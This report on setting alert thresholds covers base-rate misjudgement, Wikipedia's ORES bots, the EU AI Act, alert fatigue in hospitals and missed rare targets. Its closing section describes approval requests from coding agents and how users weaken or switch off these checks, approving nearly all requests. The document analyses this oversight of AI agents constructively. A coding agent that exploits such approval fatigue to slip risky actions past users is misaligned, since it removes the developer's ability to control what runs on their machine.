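People often mistake the sensitivity for the PPV. In a standard problem about breast cancer screening, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so the PPV is 7.8%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 doctors estimated the PPV at between 70% and 80%, close to the sensitivity. People also give too little weight to the base rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic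 reasoning* traces both errors mainly to how people picture the problem, and less to their arithmetic.

Counts make the problem easier to picture. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents the breast cancer problem as 80 women with cancer and 950 without it who all test positive. These counts already include the base rate, so a reader only has to divide 80 by 1,030 to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

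Training can help more than a change of wording. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports a study in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The doctors were given percentages, and 21% worked out the answer correctly. After the researchers taught them to turn percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could do it.

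Most people do worse than these doctors. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of many such experiments, an average of about 4% of participants solved the problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given natural frequencies, so most people still got the answer wrong even with the better format.

Professional experience is a poor guide to statistical skill. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, includes two studies that found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In a third, 29% of newly qualified doctors gave accurate estimates, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Two studies found that doctors with research experience did better. A hospital that lets its most senior doctor choose the threshold may therefore gain clinical judgment but not statistical skill.

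The task in the experiments is also easier than setting a threshold at work. Participants receive the base rate and both error rates and calculate one positive predictive value (PPV), while a manager must find the rates and compare several thresholds. Natural frequencies apply only to the place they describe, so someone has to redo the counts with the local base rate.

### Which error people would rather have

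A person who reads the error rates correctly must still decide which kind of error is worse. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey for putting this question to future users before anyone builds the system. People read about an application and rate how acceptable they find the accuracy of 16 versions of it, with sensitivity and PPV each at one of four levels from 50% to 100%. The survey describes each version using counts. In one, the user runs the clothes dryer ten times, and an electricity monitor recognises it eight times and twice reports the dryer when another appliance was on.

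Kay and colleagues tested the survey on 50 people. From the ratings they estimated a weight, *α*, for use in this formula:

score = PPV^*α* × sensitivity^(1 − *α*)

An *α* of 0 means people care only about sensitivity, 1 means they care only about PPV, and 0.5 means they give both equal weight. For a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger enters, the estimate was 0.36, so people would put up with extra false alarms to catch more intruders. When the alarm called the police instead, the estimate was 0.53.

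This difference can change which threshold is better. Suppose the alarm has a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 90% at a low threshold, and a PPV of 90% and a sensitivity of 60% at a high one. With text messages, the low threshold scores 0.78 and the high one 0.69. With calls to the police, the high threshold scores slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.73. An organisation that changes what happens after an alert should therefore look at its threshold again, even if the software and its errors stay the same.

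The survey has limits as a way to set thresholds. Every version had a PPV of at least 50%, so a hospital can't use the answers to judge whether nurses would accept sepsis alerts that are right 12% of the time. Respondents also had to imagine owning the alarm, and the survey left out the police officers who would answer the calls and the visitors wrongly flagged as burglars.

People may also misjudge their own tolerance. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts they used in Seattle, as well as imaginary forecasts with known error rates. Differences in accuracy affected the ratings of real forecasts less than those of imaginary ones, and people were more lenient towards the real ones. The survey predicted the real ratings with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 1.09 from guessing the middle rating every time. The survey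 seems more useful for finding out which error people mind more. The estimate of *α* for rain forecasts was 0.46, which leans slightly towards catching more rain, and 88% of the participants said directly that unexpected rain was worse than a false forecast of rain.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, let people experience the errors. Participants worked through 20 emails with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Its two versions each classified half of the emails correctly, but one highlighted eight emails wrongly and missed two requests, while the other highlighted two wrongly and missed eight.

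The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alerts, as many software designers assume. Instead, the 325 participants included in the analysis preferred the version that missed fewer requests. They judged it about 13 percentage points more accurate and rated it about half a point higher for acceptance on a seven-point scale. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting each error explains the result. A user can ignore a wrong highlight at a glance, but after a missed request has to find the details in the email and enter the meeting by hand. They don't expect the same preference in areas such as cancer screening, where the consequences of an error matter more than the effort of correcting it.

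Some participants saw a slider that offered fewer or more highlights. In the first experiment, those who had it felt more in control. In the second, acceptance of the version that missed eight requests fell by 0.8 points among people given no preparation, but by only 0.2 among the 18 who had used the slider. The researchers had fixed each version's errors in advance, so the slider almost certainly did not improve the assistant. A manager who judges a threshold tool by user satisfaction could therefore approve one that does not improve users' decisions.

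### Volunteers who set thresholds on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, and each one appears before anyone reviews it. Volunteers called patrollers look for damage and undo it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, built a service called ORES that estimated the probability that each edit was damaging. Volunteer programmers used these scores in filters for patrollers and in bots that undo edits automatically, and they chose their own thresholds. Many had taught themselves to program and knew little about statistics.

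At first, the ORES team wrote a few thresholds into the service's settings and had to reinstall the service whenever someone needed a different one, which burdened the team and delayed the volunteers. The team then let programmers request a threshold by stating what they wanted to achieve. A programmer could ask for the threshold that gives patrollers the fewest edits to check while still catching at least 75% of the damage. For a bot, a programmer might ask for the threshold that catches the most damage while ensuring that at least 90% of the edits the bot undoes are damaging.

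In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, the patrollers' request returned a threshold of 0.299, with a PPV of 21.5% and a coverage of 88%. On an ordinary day, patrollers would check about 17,000 edits and find about 3,700 damaging ones, while about 1,200 more would get past the filter. The programmer didn't need to know what a score of 0.299 meant. Wikipedia's recent changes page used the same method and requested a new threshold whenever the team updated the model, so an old model's threshold did not stay in use by accident.

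A programmer could still ignore all this and type in a number. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which undid every edit that scored above a threshold, but the threshold was far too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES gave their edits bad scores. The team hadn't known about the bot and took some time to understand the complaints. Spanish editors then listed the bot's mistakes on a shared page and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. Another bot, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold.

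Halfaker and Geiger conclude that people can take part in such decisions without advanced knowledge of how to evaluate these models. The editors judged the bot's visible errors well, but too high a threshold would have left vandalism in place, and nobody is notified when a bot fails to undo damage. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) notes that most feedback about such software starts when an editor happens to notice one bad prediction while doing something else. It offers a tool that lets editors label a chosen set of edits and estimate how often the software flags good edits or misses damaging ones.

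### What a slider can teach

Two research teams built interfaces to help programmers choose ORES thresholds. *PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) combines a threshold slider with a chart of sensitivity, PPV and the false-positive rate. A picture below it shows edits as coloured shapes, so the user can see how many the software would flag correctly and wrongly. In the worked example, a user tries 0.5 and 0.3 and settles on 0.4. At 0.4, the software flags 8% of all edits (2% correctly and 6% wrongly) and correctly passes 91%. The remaining 1% or so are damaging edits that it misses.

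Rounding these figures loses a lot of information when the base rate is low. If the screen shows 2% of edits as damage that the software caught and 1% as damage that it missed, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about half to more than four-fifths. Each percentage point is also about 1,400 edits a day on English Wikipedia. Users can avoid the problem by also reading the chart, which gives the exact sensitivity. Kinkeldey and colleagues had not yet tested the interface with editors.

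*Wikipedia ORES Explorer* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) began with interviews of six people who had worked with ORES. The interviews showed that some programmers used a threshold of 50% simply because it looked like the default. One interviewee said that everything they knew about machine learning came from ORES, and that they kept having to look up the terms.

The team then built the Explorer, a website with a threshold slider, explanations of each term, a page that recommends thresholds for different uses, and a comparison of error rates for newcomers and experienced editors. Ten people tried it while planning either a tool for human reviewers or a bot. Five were from Wikipedia, and the other five were designers, product managers and students from outside it. Some had trouble with the basic terms. One designer from Amazon said it was more important to reduce false positives, then realised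 they had meant false negatives. A Wikipedian said they always forgot which was which.

People seem to have learned from the slider which way to move the threshold. When the researchers asked them to protect good edits, all ten raised it. The seven who planned review tools chose an average of 0.48, and the three who planned bots chose 0.61. A higher threshold makes sense for bots because no person checks a bot's decision before it takes effect. The recommendation page was quicker to use, but one participant found it less educational and another wanted to know where the suggested number came from.

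The Explorer may have taught them less about workload. It used 500 edits chosen at random from ORES's training data. For the comparison of newcomers and experienced editors, Ye and colleagues selected equal numbers of damaging and good edits from the 500 for each group, because damaging edits would have been hard to see at their true share of about 4%. Balancing the edits this way raises PPV considerably. Halfaker and Geiger report that at a threshold of 0.32, ORES had a sensitivity of 75%, a false-positive rate of 8.7% and a PPV of 23%. With the same error rates but equal numbers of damaging and good edits, the PPV would be 90%. A person who judged the workload from the balanced comparison could expect nine in ten flagged edits to be damaging, when in practice fewer than one in four would be.

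Seven of the ten participants also wanted to keep accuracy high before considering anything else. That is reasonable when half of the edits are damaging, but only about 4% of real edits are, so a filter that flags nothing is right about 96% of the time.

The comparison of editors had little influence on people's choices. ORES wrongly flagged good edits by newcomers more often than good edits by experienced editors. Eight of the ten participants found this easy to see, but seven attributed it to a natural cause, such as the software having more examples of edits by experienced people, and were not worried about fairness. The participants did not include the newcomers whose edits a bot might undo.

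Eight of the ten participants said they trusted the software more after using the Explorer. All ten used the Explorer, so the interviews can't show which thresholds they would have chosen without it, or whether their choices would have worked on the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing.

### Who should choose

Ye and colleagues also found that participants from Wikipedia chose an average threshold of 0.58, while outsiders chose 0.46. They suggest that Wikipedians know what reviewing edits is like and so worried more about sending reviewers too many false alerts. With only ten participants, the gap could be due to chance, or it could have arisen because more of the Wikipedians planned bots. If the gap is real, knowledge of the work changed the choice even though everyone had the same charts.

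The supplier is one of four candidates usually considered for setting the threshold. It has seen how the score behaves with many customers and can change the default whenever it changes the model. Without a supplier's default, a small organisation may realistically have to guess. However, the supplier doesn't know the local base rate, the number of reviewers or the harm an error causes there. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds in four health systems to catch the same share of cases. Users may also take a default as advice, as the programmers who stayed with 50% did.

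Specialists can avoid most of the mistakes seen in the experiments with doctors by checking whether the scores are calibrated, keeping some cases for a final test and noticing when the sample is too small. But a specialist who delivers only a finished threshold has also decided how many false alerts a missed case is worth, usually without asking anyone. Specialists are scarce too, and the ORES team found it hard to keep up even when it only had to enter thresholds for other people.

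An operator with a good tool knows the cases, feels the workload and can react within a day when either changes. The main objection to letting operators set the threshold is that they feel some errors much more than others, as the police forces did when they complained about lost leads and got the face-matching threshold lowered again. A tool also adds work. *DECODE* (2026) describes an interface for finding out why automatic explanations of a language model's inner workings go wrong. Experts who tried it said that having so much freedom to choose a confidence threshold added mental effort unrelated to their task.

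A committee can include the people the errors harm, and its decision has more authority than one manager's. On Spanish Wikipedia, editors whose work the bot had undone could join the discussion that stopped it. But a committee needs time to meet, and it will tend to react to the errors that people complain about. Without an estimate of missed cases, it will probably keep moving the threshold to reduce complaints. It also represents only its members. Nobody on the council of police chiefs, for example, speaks for the people in the custody photographs.

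It is best to divide the job, because how much each kind of error matters is a question of values, and the threshold can be calculated from the answer. The people who do the work and those harmed by mistakes should set the requirement in terms they can judge, such as "at most one in ten edits the bot undoes may be good". A specialist or software can then find the threshold that meets it, and the operators can watch the results and stop the system if it fails. Requests to ORES worked much like this, and so did the sepsis alerts at Intermountain, where clinicians chose a sensitivity and a daily limit on false alerts before anyone looked at a score.

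How much of this an organisation needs depends on who suffers from a mistake. A default and a slider are enough for a person whose own email program highlights too many meetings. When mistakes harm patients, suspects or the other side in a lawsuit, the operator shouldn't set the requirement alone.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for part of this knowledge between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. The main duties will apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including certain policing tools and many medical devices.

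Under Article 13, the supplier must give users instructions that state how accurate the system was in testing, which accuracy measures the supplier used, what accuracy users can expect, and which foreseeable circumstances could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

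Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 4 also requires suppliers and users of any AI system, including those that are not high-risk, to take measures so that their staff understand AI well enough for their work.

None of these four articles specifies who should choose a review threshold, and Article 13 does not specify which measure of accuracy a supplier must report. The instructions might therefore give only an AUC, which does not help a user choose a threshold. The most useful instructions would list the sensitivity and the false-positive rate at several thresholds, the number of cases behind each figure and the base rate in the test. A user could combine these with local records to fill in a table like the one for the inspection plant.

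The Act does not set a competence exam either, and the experiments with doctors suggest that neither a professional title nor long experience is good evidence of competence. An organisation can test the person who will oversee the system by giving them the local base rate and the two error rates, then asking how many of the next 100 alerts will be real and how many problems will go unflagged in a month. Someone who can't answer even with the help of a table needs training, or a colleague who can answer, before taking responsibility for the threshold.

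## How reviewers respond to frequent and rare alerts

Someone who can answer those questions may still choose a poor threshold if they assume that reviewers work equally well at any threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many cases reviewers see and how many of them are real problems, and both affect how carefully reviewers look. When alerts are frequent and mostly false, reviewers pay less attention and respond less, an effect called alert fatigue. Reviewers can also miss problems in a short queue if real problems are rare.

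### Responding as often as alarms are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

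Probability matching works badly unless people can tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and a student answers 75 at random. The student will respond correctly to about 62 alarms, whereas answering every alarm would be correct 75 times. If only 25 alarms are true and the student answers 25 at random, about 19 true alarms go unanswered.

The same habit in the inspection plant would cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. At threshold A, 15.5% of flagged parts are faulty, so inspectors who examined a random 15.5% of them would see 28 of the 180 faulty parts. At threshold B, 38% are faulty, so inspectors who examined a random 38% would see 46 of the 120 faulty parts. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick parts that look suspicious, but the more they relied on the flag alone, the closer their results would be to these numbers.

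In later experiments, many more people treated all alarms alike. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant control room, where the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check whether an alarm was true, most either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. They ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were true. When participants could check, these extreme responses were much less common, except with the least reliable alarms. A manager who learns that staff answer 60% of alerts therefore cannot tell whether everyone answers some of them or 60% of the staff answer all of them.

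Most reviewers can check an alert, but they do so less often when alerts are usually right. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people handled alarms alongside another task. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, people followed about 7% more of the alarms without checking and checked about 5% fewer, though the second figure comes from only three publications. Above a PPV of about 70%, people accepted alarms unchecked more often than they checked them. A threshold that produces mostly true alerts therefore also carries a risk, because a police officer who has confirmed nine correct matches in a row may check the tenth less carefully.

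### How unreliable an aid can be

People can do worse with an aid that makes many mistakes than with no aid. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the point at which this happens by collecting experiments in which people did the same task with and without an imperfect aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the American aviation regulator, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons as positive if people did significantly better with the aid, negative if they did significantly worse, and zero if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its decisions that were right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

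Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies, and measured the size of each difference, not just whether it was significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they put the crossing point at 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point. So there is little evidence for the often-quoted figure of 70%.

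It is also easy to misuse, because reliability, unlike PPV, includes every sound case that the software correctly does not flag. Threshold A has a reliability of 90%, and the Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan had a reliability of about 80%, although most of their alerts were false.

Rein and colleagues had difficulty measuring the reliability of software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval, when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none. They looked for a minimum positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) instead, but the experiments showed no dependable link between PPV and whether the aid helped. A manager therefore has no general figure to copy and needs to measure how the organisation's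 own reviewers respond.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have measured how doctors respond to alerts for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a harmful combination or a wrong dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies, covering only alerts about drug combinations, and found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

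High override rates do not prove that doctors have stopped reading alerts, because many overrides are correct. A patient may have taken the flagged drug combination for years without trouble. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors compared overrides with patients' records and published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug combinations alone.

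In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 60 of every 1,000 allergy alerts and about 690 of every 1,000 kidney alerts. A hospital that compared only the override rates would have treated the two kinds of alert alike, but it needed fewer allergy alerts and more attention to the kidney alerts.

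A doctor may also override an alert and still act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) notes that some doctors dismiss the warning, then stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. The computer records the alert as ignored, even though it worked. In the same hospital, 88% of the people surveyed rated the system as at least moderately useful.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether doctors ignore alerts because they have too much to take in or because they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Doctors were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more of them per visit, especially when the software repeated a reminder for the same patient. There was no sign that they gradually grew used to a new alert.

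*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) also found that each additional alert made an override more likely. It attributes this partly to warnings about repeat prescriptions of painkillers that patients already tolerated, so a doctor might have had better grounds for dismissing the fifth warning than the first. Fatigue and good judgment can produce the same override rate, and telling them apart requires reading a sample of the records.

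There is less evidence on how alerts affect patients than on how clinicians respond to them. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, with a total of 43,413 patients. Alerts about drug combinations roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed a prescription, though the confidence interval extended down to almost no effect. The results were consistent with anything from a 44% fall to a 34% rise in the odds of a harmful interaction.

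*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a broader review of 69 studies on many kinds of drug alert, is more favourable. Most of the studies that looked at patients reported a benefit. The review describes the evidence for kidney alerts as particularly convincing, although that evidence comes from a single study. Kidney alerts are also the ones that doctors in Nanji's study most often dismissed wrongly.

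### Monitor alarms on hospital wards

Nurses face far more alarms than doctors do. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes two Duke University hospitals in North Carolina that linked alerts to NEWS, a score based on vital signs. The software sent 175,357 alerts about 42,920 patients, roughly four per patient, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. The rate of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower at one hospital and 10% lower at the other than before the alerts began, but both differences could be due to chance.

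Amusa and colleagues contrast this with COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego that sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all of them, and the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. The contrast suggests that people take rare alerts more seriously, but it can't show how much rarity contributed to the benefit. COMPOSER is also a different model for a different condition, and other changes at the hospital may have lowered the death rate.

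Bedside monitors also use thresholds, such as a blood-oxygen level of 90%. Most also have a delay, which is how long a reading must stay past the threshold before the alarm sounds. A slightly lower threshold or a longer delay can prevent many alarms for dips that correct themselves. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018) describes an intensive-care unit where the hospital had lowered the oxygen threshold from 90% to 88% and extended the delay from 10 to 15 seconds.

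In *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (2014), Whalen, Covelle and colleagues widened the heart-rate limits on one ward and made nurses respond to every remaining alarm. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital found no harm from missed heart problems. But one ward is too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, even 1,000 patients without a harmful miss would be consistent with a rate of up to three in 1,000.

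*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study of a Kenyan unit for newborns, cites analyses in which adjusted alarm delays did not weaken monitoring before cardiac emergencies or urgent transfers. A unit can also check safety directly. While trying to halve its self-correcting oxygen alarms, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, the Mayo Clinic's intensive-care unit for newborns tracked how long the babies' oxygen levels stayed between 90% and 95% (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*). This measure would show a problem long before the unit had enough deaths or injuries to count.

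Fewer alarms do not always restore attention. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default settings of the heart monitors in an intensive-care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Nurses who have spent years learning that alarms are false may need time, and many true alarms, to unlearn it. Some never got that chance because their hospitals switched the alarms off or avoided them when nurses could not keep up, according to the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026). In that review, 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors reported mainly negative effects.

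### When real problems are rare

Reviewers with plenty of time also miss things, especially rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30% and gave up searching sooner.

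Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of these misses might be slips. Someone who has answered "no tool" dozens of times may press the same key again before noticing a tool in the picture. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. A review screen should therefore have an undo button, but haste at the keyboard is unlikely to explain the effect among professionals.

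In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread the scans over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. This session was separate from their daily work, which may have made them more careful.

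In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell targets from other objects as well as before when targets were rare. They traced the effect mainly to people wanting more evidence before reporting a target. In effect, the reviewer applies a second threshold after the software's, and raises it when the queue contains few real problems.

Lowering the software's threshold therefore tends to harm review in two ways. It makes the queue longer, and because the added cases have lower scores, real problems make up a smaller share of it. In the second inspection plant, where 4.3% of the parts flagged at threshold A are faulty, inspectors might miss more than one fault in ten even with plenty of time.

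A short queue does not keep reviewers alert when the software is very accurate. The steel-inspection prototype sent people 237 images, and the software was wrong about only two. A reviewer who has agreed with the software 150 times in a row has little reason to expect it to be wrong about the next image.

Rarity may also weaken the checks on unflagged cases. In the earlier legal example, the lawyers found only 15 relevant documents among the 1,500 they sampled, so they could easily have overlooked others and overestimated their recall.

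### What overload costs the inspection plant

The earlier cost calculation assumed that inspectors catch 90% of the faults in the parts they check, however many parts they check. Threshold A then cost the plant 13,400 a month and threshold B 19,980. But the team can examine only 400 parts a month properly, and threshold A flags 1,160. If the inspectors hurry through all of them and catch only 50% of the faults, they find 90 and miss 90. The software also leaves 20 faults unflagged, so 110 reach customers, at a cost of 22,000. With 5,800 for the reviews, the total is 27,800.

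That share is far below the break-even point of about 72%, so threshold B would now be much cheaper. The inspectors would also find more faults (108 instead of 90) while checking about a quarter as many parts.

The rule for deciding whether to review a single case does not account for this problem. If inspectors catch half of the faults, a review is worth its cost when the risk of a fault is above 5 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 5%. Of the 844 parts that threshold A adds, 7.1% are faulty, so they seem worth checking. Checking them costs 4,220 and prevents 6,000 in losses, a gain of 1,780. But the extra work also makes inspectors miss 48 more faults among the 316 parts that threshold B would have flagged anyway. Those faults cost 9,600, which leaves the plant worse off by 7,820 a month. A manager who considers each case separately will keep adding cases that look worthwhile without seeing that they cause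 inspectors to miss faults in the others.

Reviewers can receive too many cases even if they never tire, if the software is better than they are at the easy ones. Konuk, Welch and colleagues studied software that classifies ovarian tumours in ultrasound images and refers the cases it is unsure of to a doctor (*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, 2024). They had 66 doctors' readings of scans from 3,652 patients, about 14 readings per patient, so they could calculate how the doctors and the software together would perform at every possible threshold.

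As the software referred more cases to doctors, performance improved at first, then got worse. Doctors made fewer mistakes than the software in cases where it was unsure but more where it was confident, so referring the confident cases added errors. Performance was best when the software settled 95% of cases with one method of measuring confidence, and 60% with another. On images from types of scanner the software had not been trained on, doctors and software together scored about 4% higher than either alone on F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity. The combination also used 75% less of the doctors' time.

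Konuk and colleagues used readings that doctors had already made, so fatigue did not contribute to the decline. In a clinic, more referrals might also make each reading less careful, which would move the best threshold towards fewer referrals. However, the software needed to refer more cases in hospitals whose data it had not been trained on, and the researchers warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit data from new hospitals.

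### Changing the queue

When reviewers can't examine every flagged case, the order of the queue matters. The table compares ways for the plant's inspectors to handle the parts flagged at threshold A. The last two rows assume that the inspectors stop after 400 parts and catch 90% of the faults in the parts they inspect.

| How inspectors work | Parts checked | Faults found | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
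| Check all 1,160 in a hurry | 1,160 | 90 | 27,800 |
| Check 400 chosen at random | 400 | 56 | about 30,800 |
| Check the 400 with the highest scores | 400 | 113 | about 19,300 |

Ranking saves about 11,500 a month compared with a random choice, and needs no new software beyond a sorted list. Faults are also more common at the top of the list, which should help inspectors stay alert. Hospitals already use such lists. At Duke, staff could act on only about 25% of the discharged patients a score had flagged as likely to return, so they had to choose among them. But Amusa and colleagues report little outcome data for ranked lists, and cases near the bottom may never get a review, which is dangerous if the software scores one group of patients too low.

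Removing repeated alerts is another option. The study of painkiller alerts suggests silencing a warning for about a year once a doctor has considered it, since doctors were more likely to accept alerts when more than 409 days had passed between prescriptions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examines a related approach, using notes in a patient's record to identify allergy warnings about drugs the patient already tolerates. Both approaches rely on a fact about the patient that makes the alert unnecessary. Silencing alerts based on elapsed time alone is riskier, as the sepsis alerts in Boston showed.

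Some systems instead learn which alerts each doctor dismisses and stop showing them. In the clinics that Nanji studied, such software would have hidden the kidney alerts, because doctors dismissed them as often as the allergy alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that learned suppression, ranking alerts by severity and making doctors justify overrides were each feasible in single-site studies. Written reasons may add little, since the most common one in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed was "Will monitor". Blocking a prescription outright can delay treatment that patients need immediately, as happened to four patients in a trial of a near-total block on one pair of drugs.

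Telling people how often alerts are right seems to help a little. In Schuler's experiments, participants who received this information adjusted to the alarms slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. The second group also adjusted, because participants found out after each trial whether the alarm had been right. A reviewer who never hears what happened to a dismissed case cannot learn this way, so a monthly list of outcomes may be more useful than a single PPV figure.

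Rotating reviewers limits the time anyone spends on a dull or crowded queue. European aviation rules normally let airport screeners watch X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. That limit suits quick visual checks, but a lawyer who had to change tasks that often would lose time rereading documents.

Planted test cases have better experimental support as a way to reduce misses when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce such misses in their 2007 experiments, and most failed. A short burst of pictures with frequent targets and immediate feedback did help, and people continued to find more of the rare targets afterwards. A factory could begin each shift with a few minutes of inspecting parts already known to be good or faulty, half of them faulty.

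Planted cases mixed into the ordinary queue also measure the share of faults inspectors catch, which the plant needs to compare the two thresholds. If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%, so the true share could still be below the break-even point of 72%. If they find 45 of 50, the interval is 78% to 97%, which is high enough to justify keeping threshold A. Checking 50 extra parts costs 250, far less than the 14,400 a month the plant loses at threshold A if the share falls from 90% to 50% without anyone noticing.

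## Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent is a program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. A wrong command can delete files or publish a password, so the agent pauses before some actions and asks the user to approve them. The user is usually a developer, who may understand the commands well but has probably never measured how many dangerous actions get past the rule that decides when to ask. The developer has a long queue of mostly harmless requests, and people miss problems when the queue is long or when problems are rare.

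The companies that make these agents have published figures on how users respond to approval requests. The figures are self-reported, and the companies benefit when customers let the agents work with fewer interruptions.

### When an agent asks

The simplest rules use no score. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees, describes an illustrative 10,000 actions at the company. The sandbox rule would have interrupted the user for 720 of them.

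Such a rule works like a very low risk threshold, since it flags anything that might do harm. Many users respond by weakening it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off.

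### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, so they do not approve everything.

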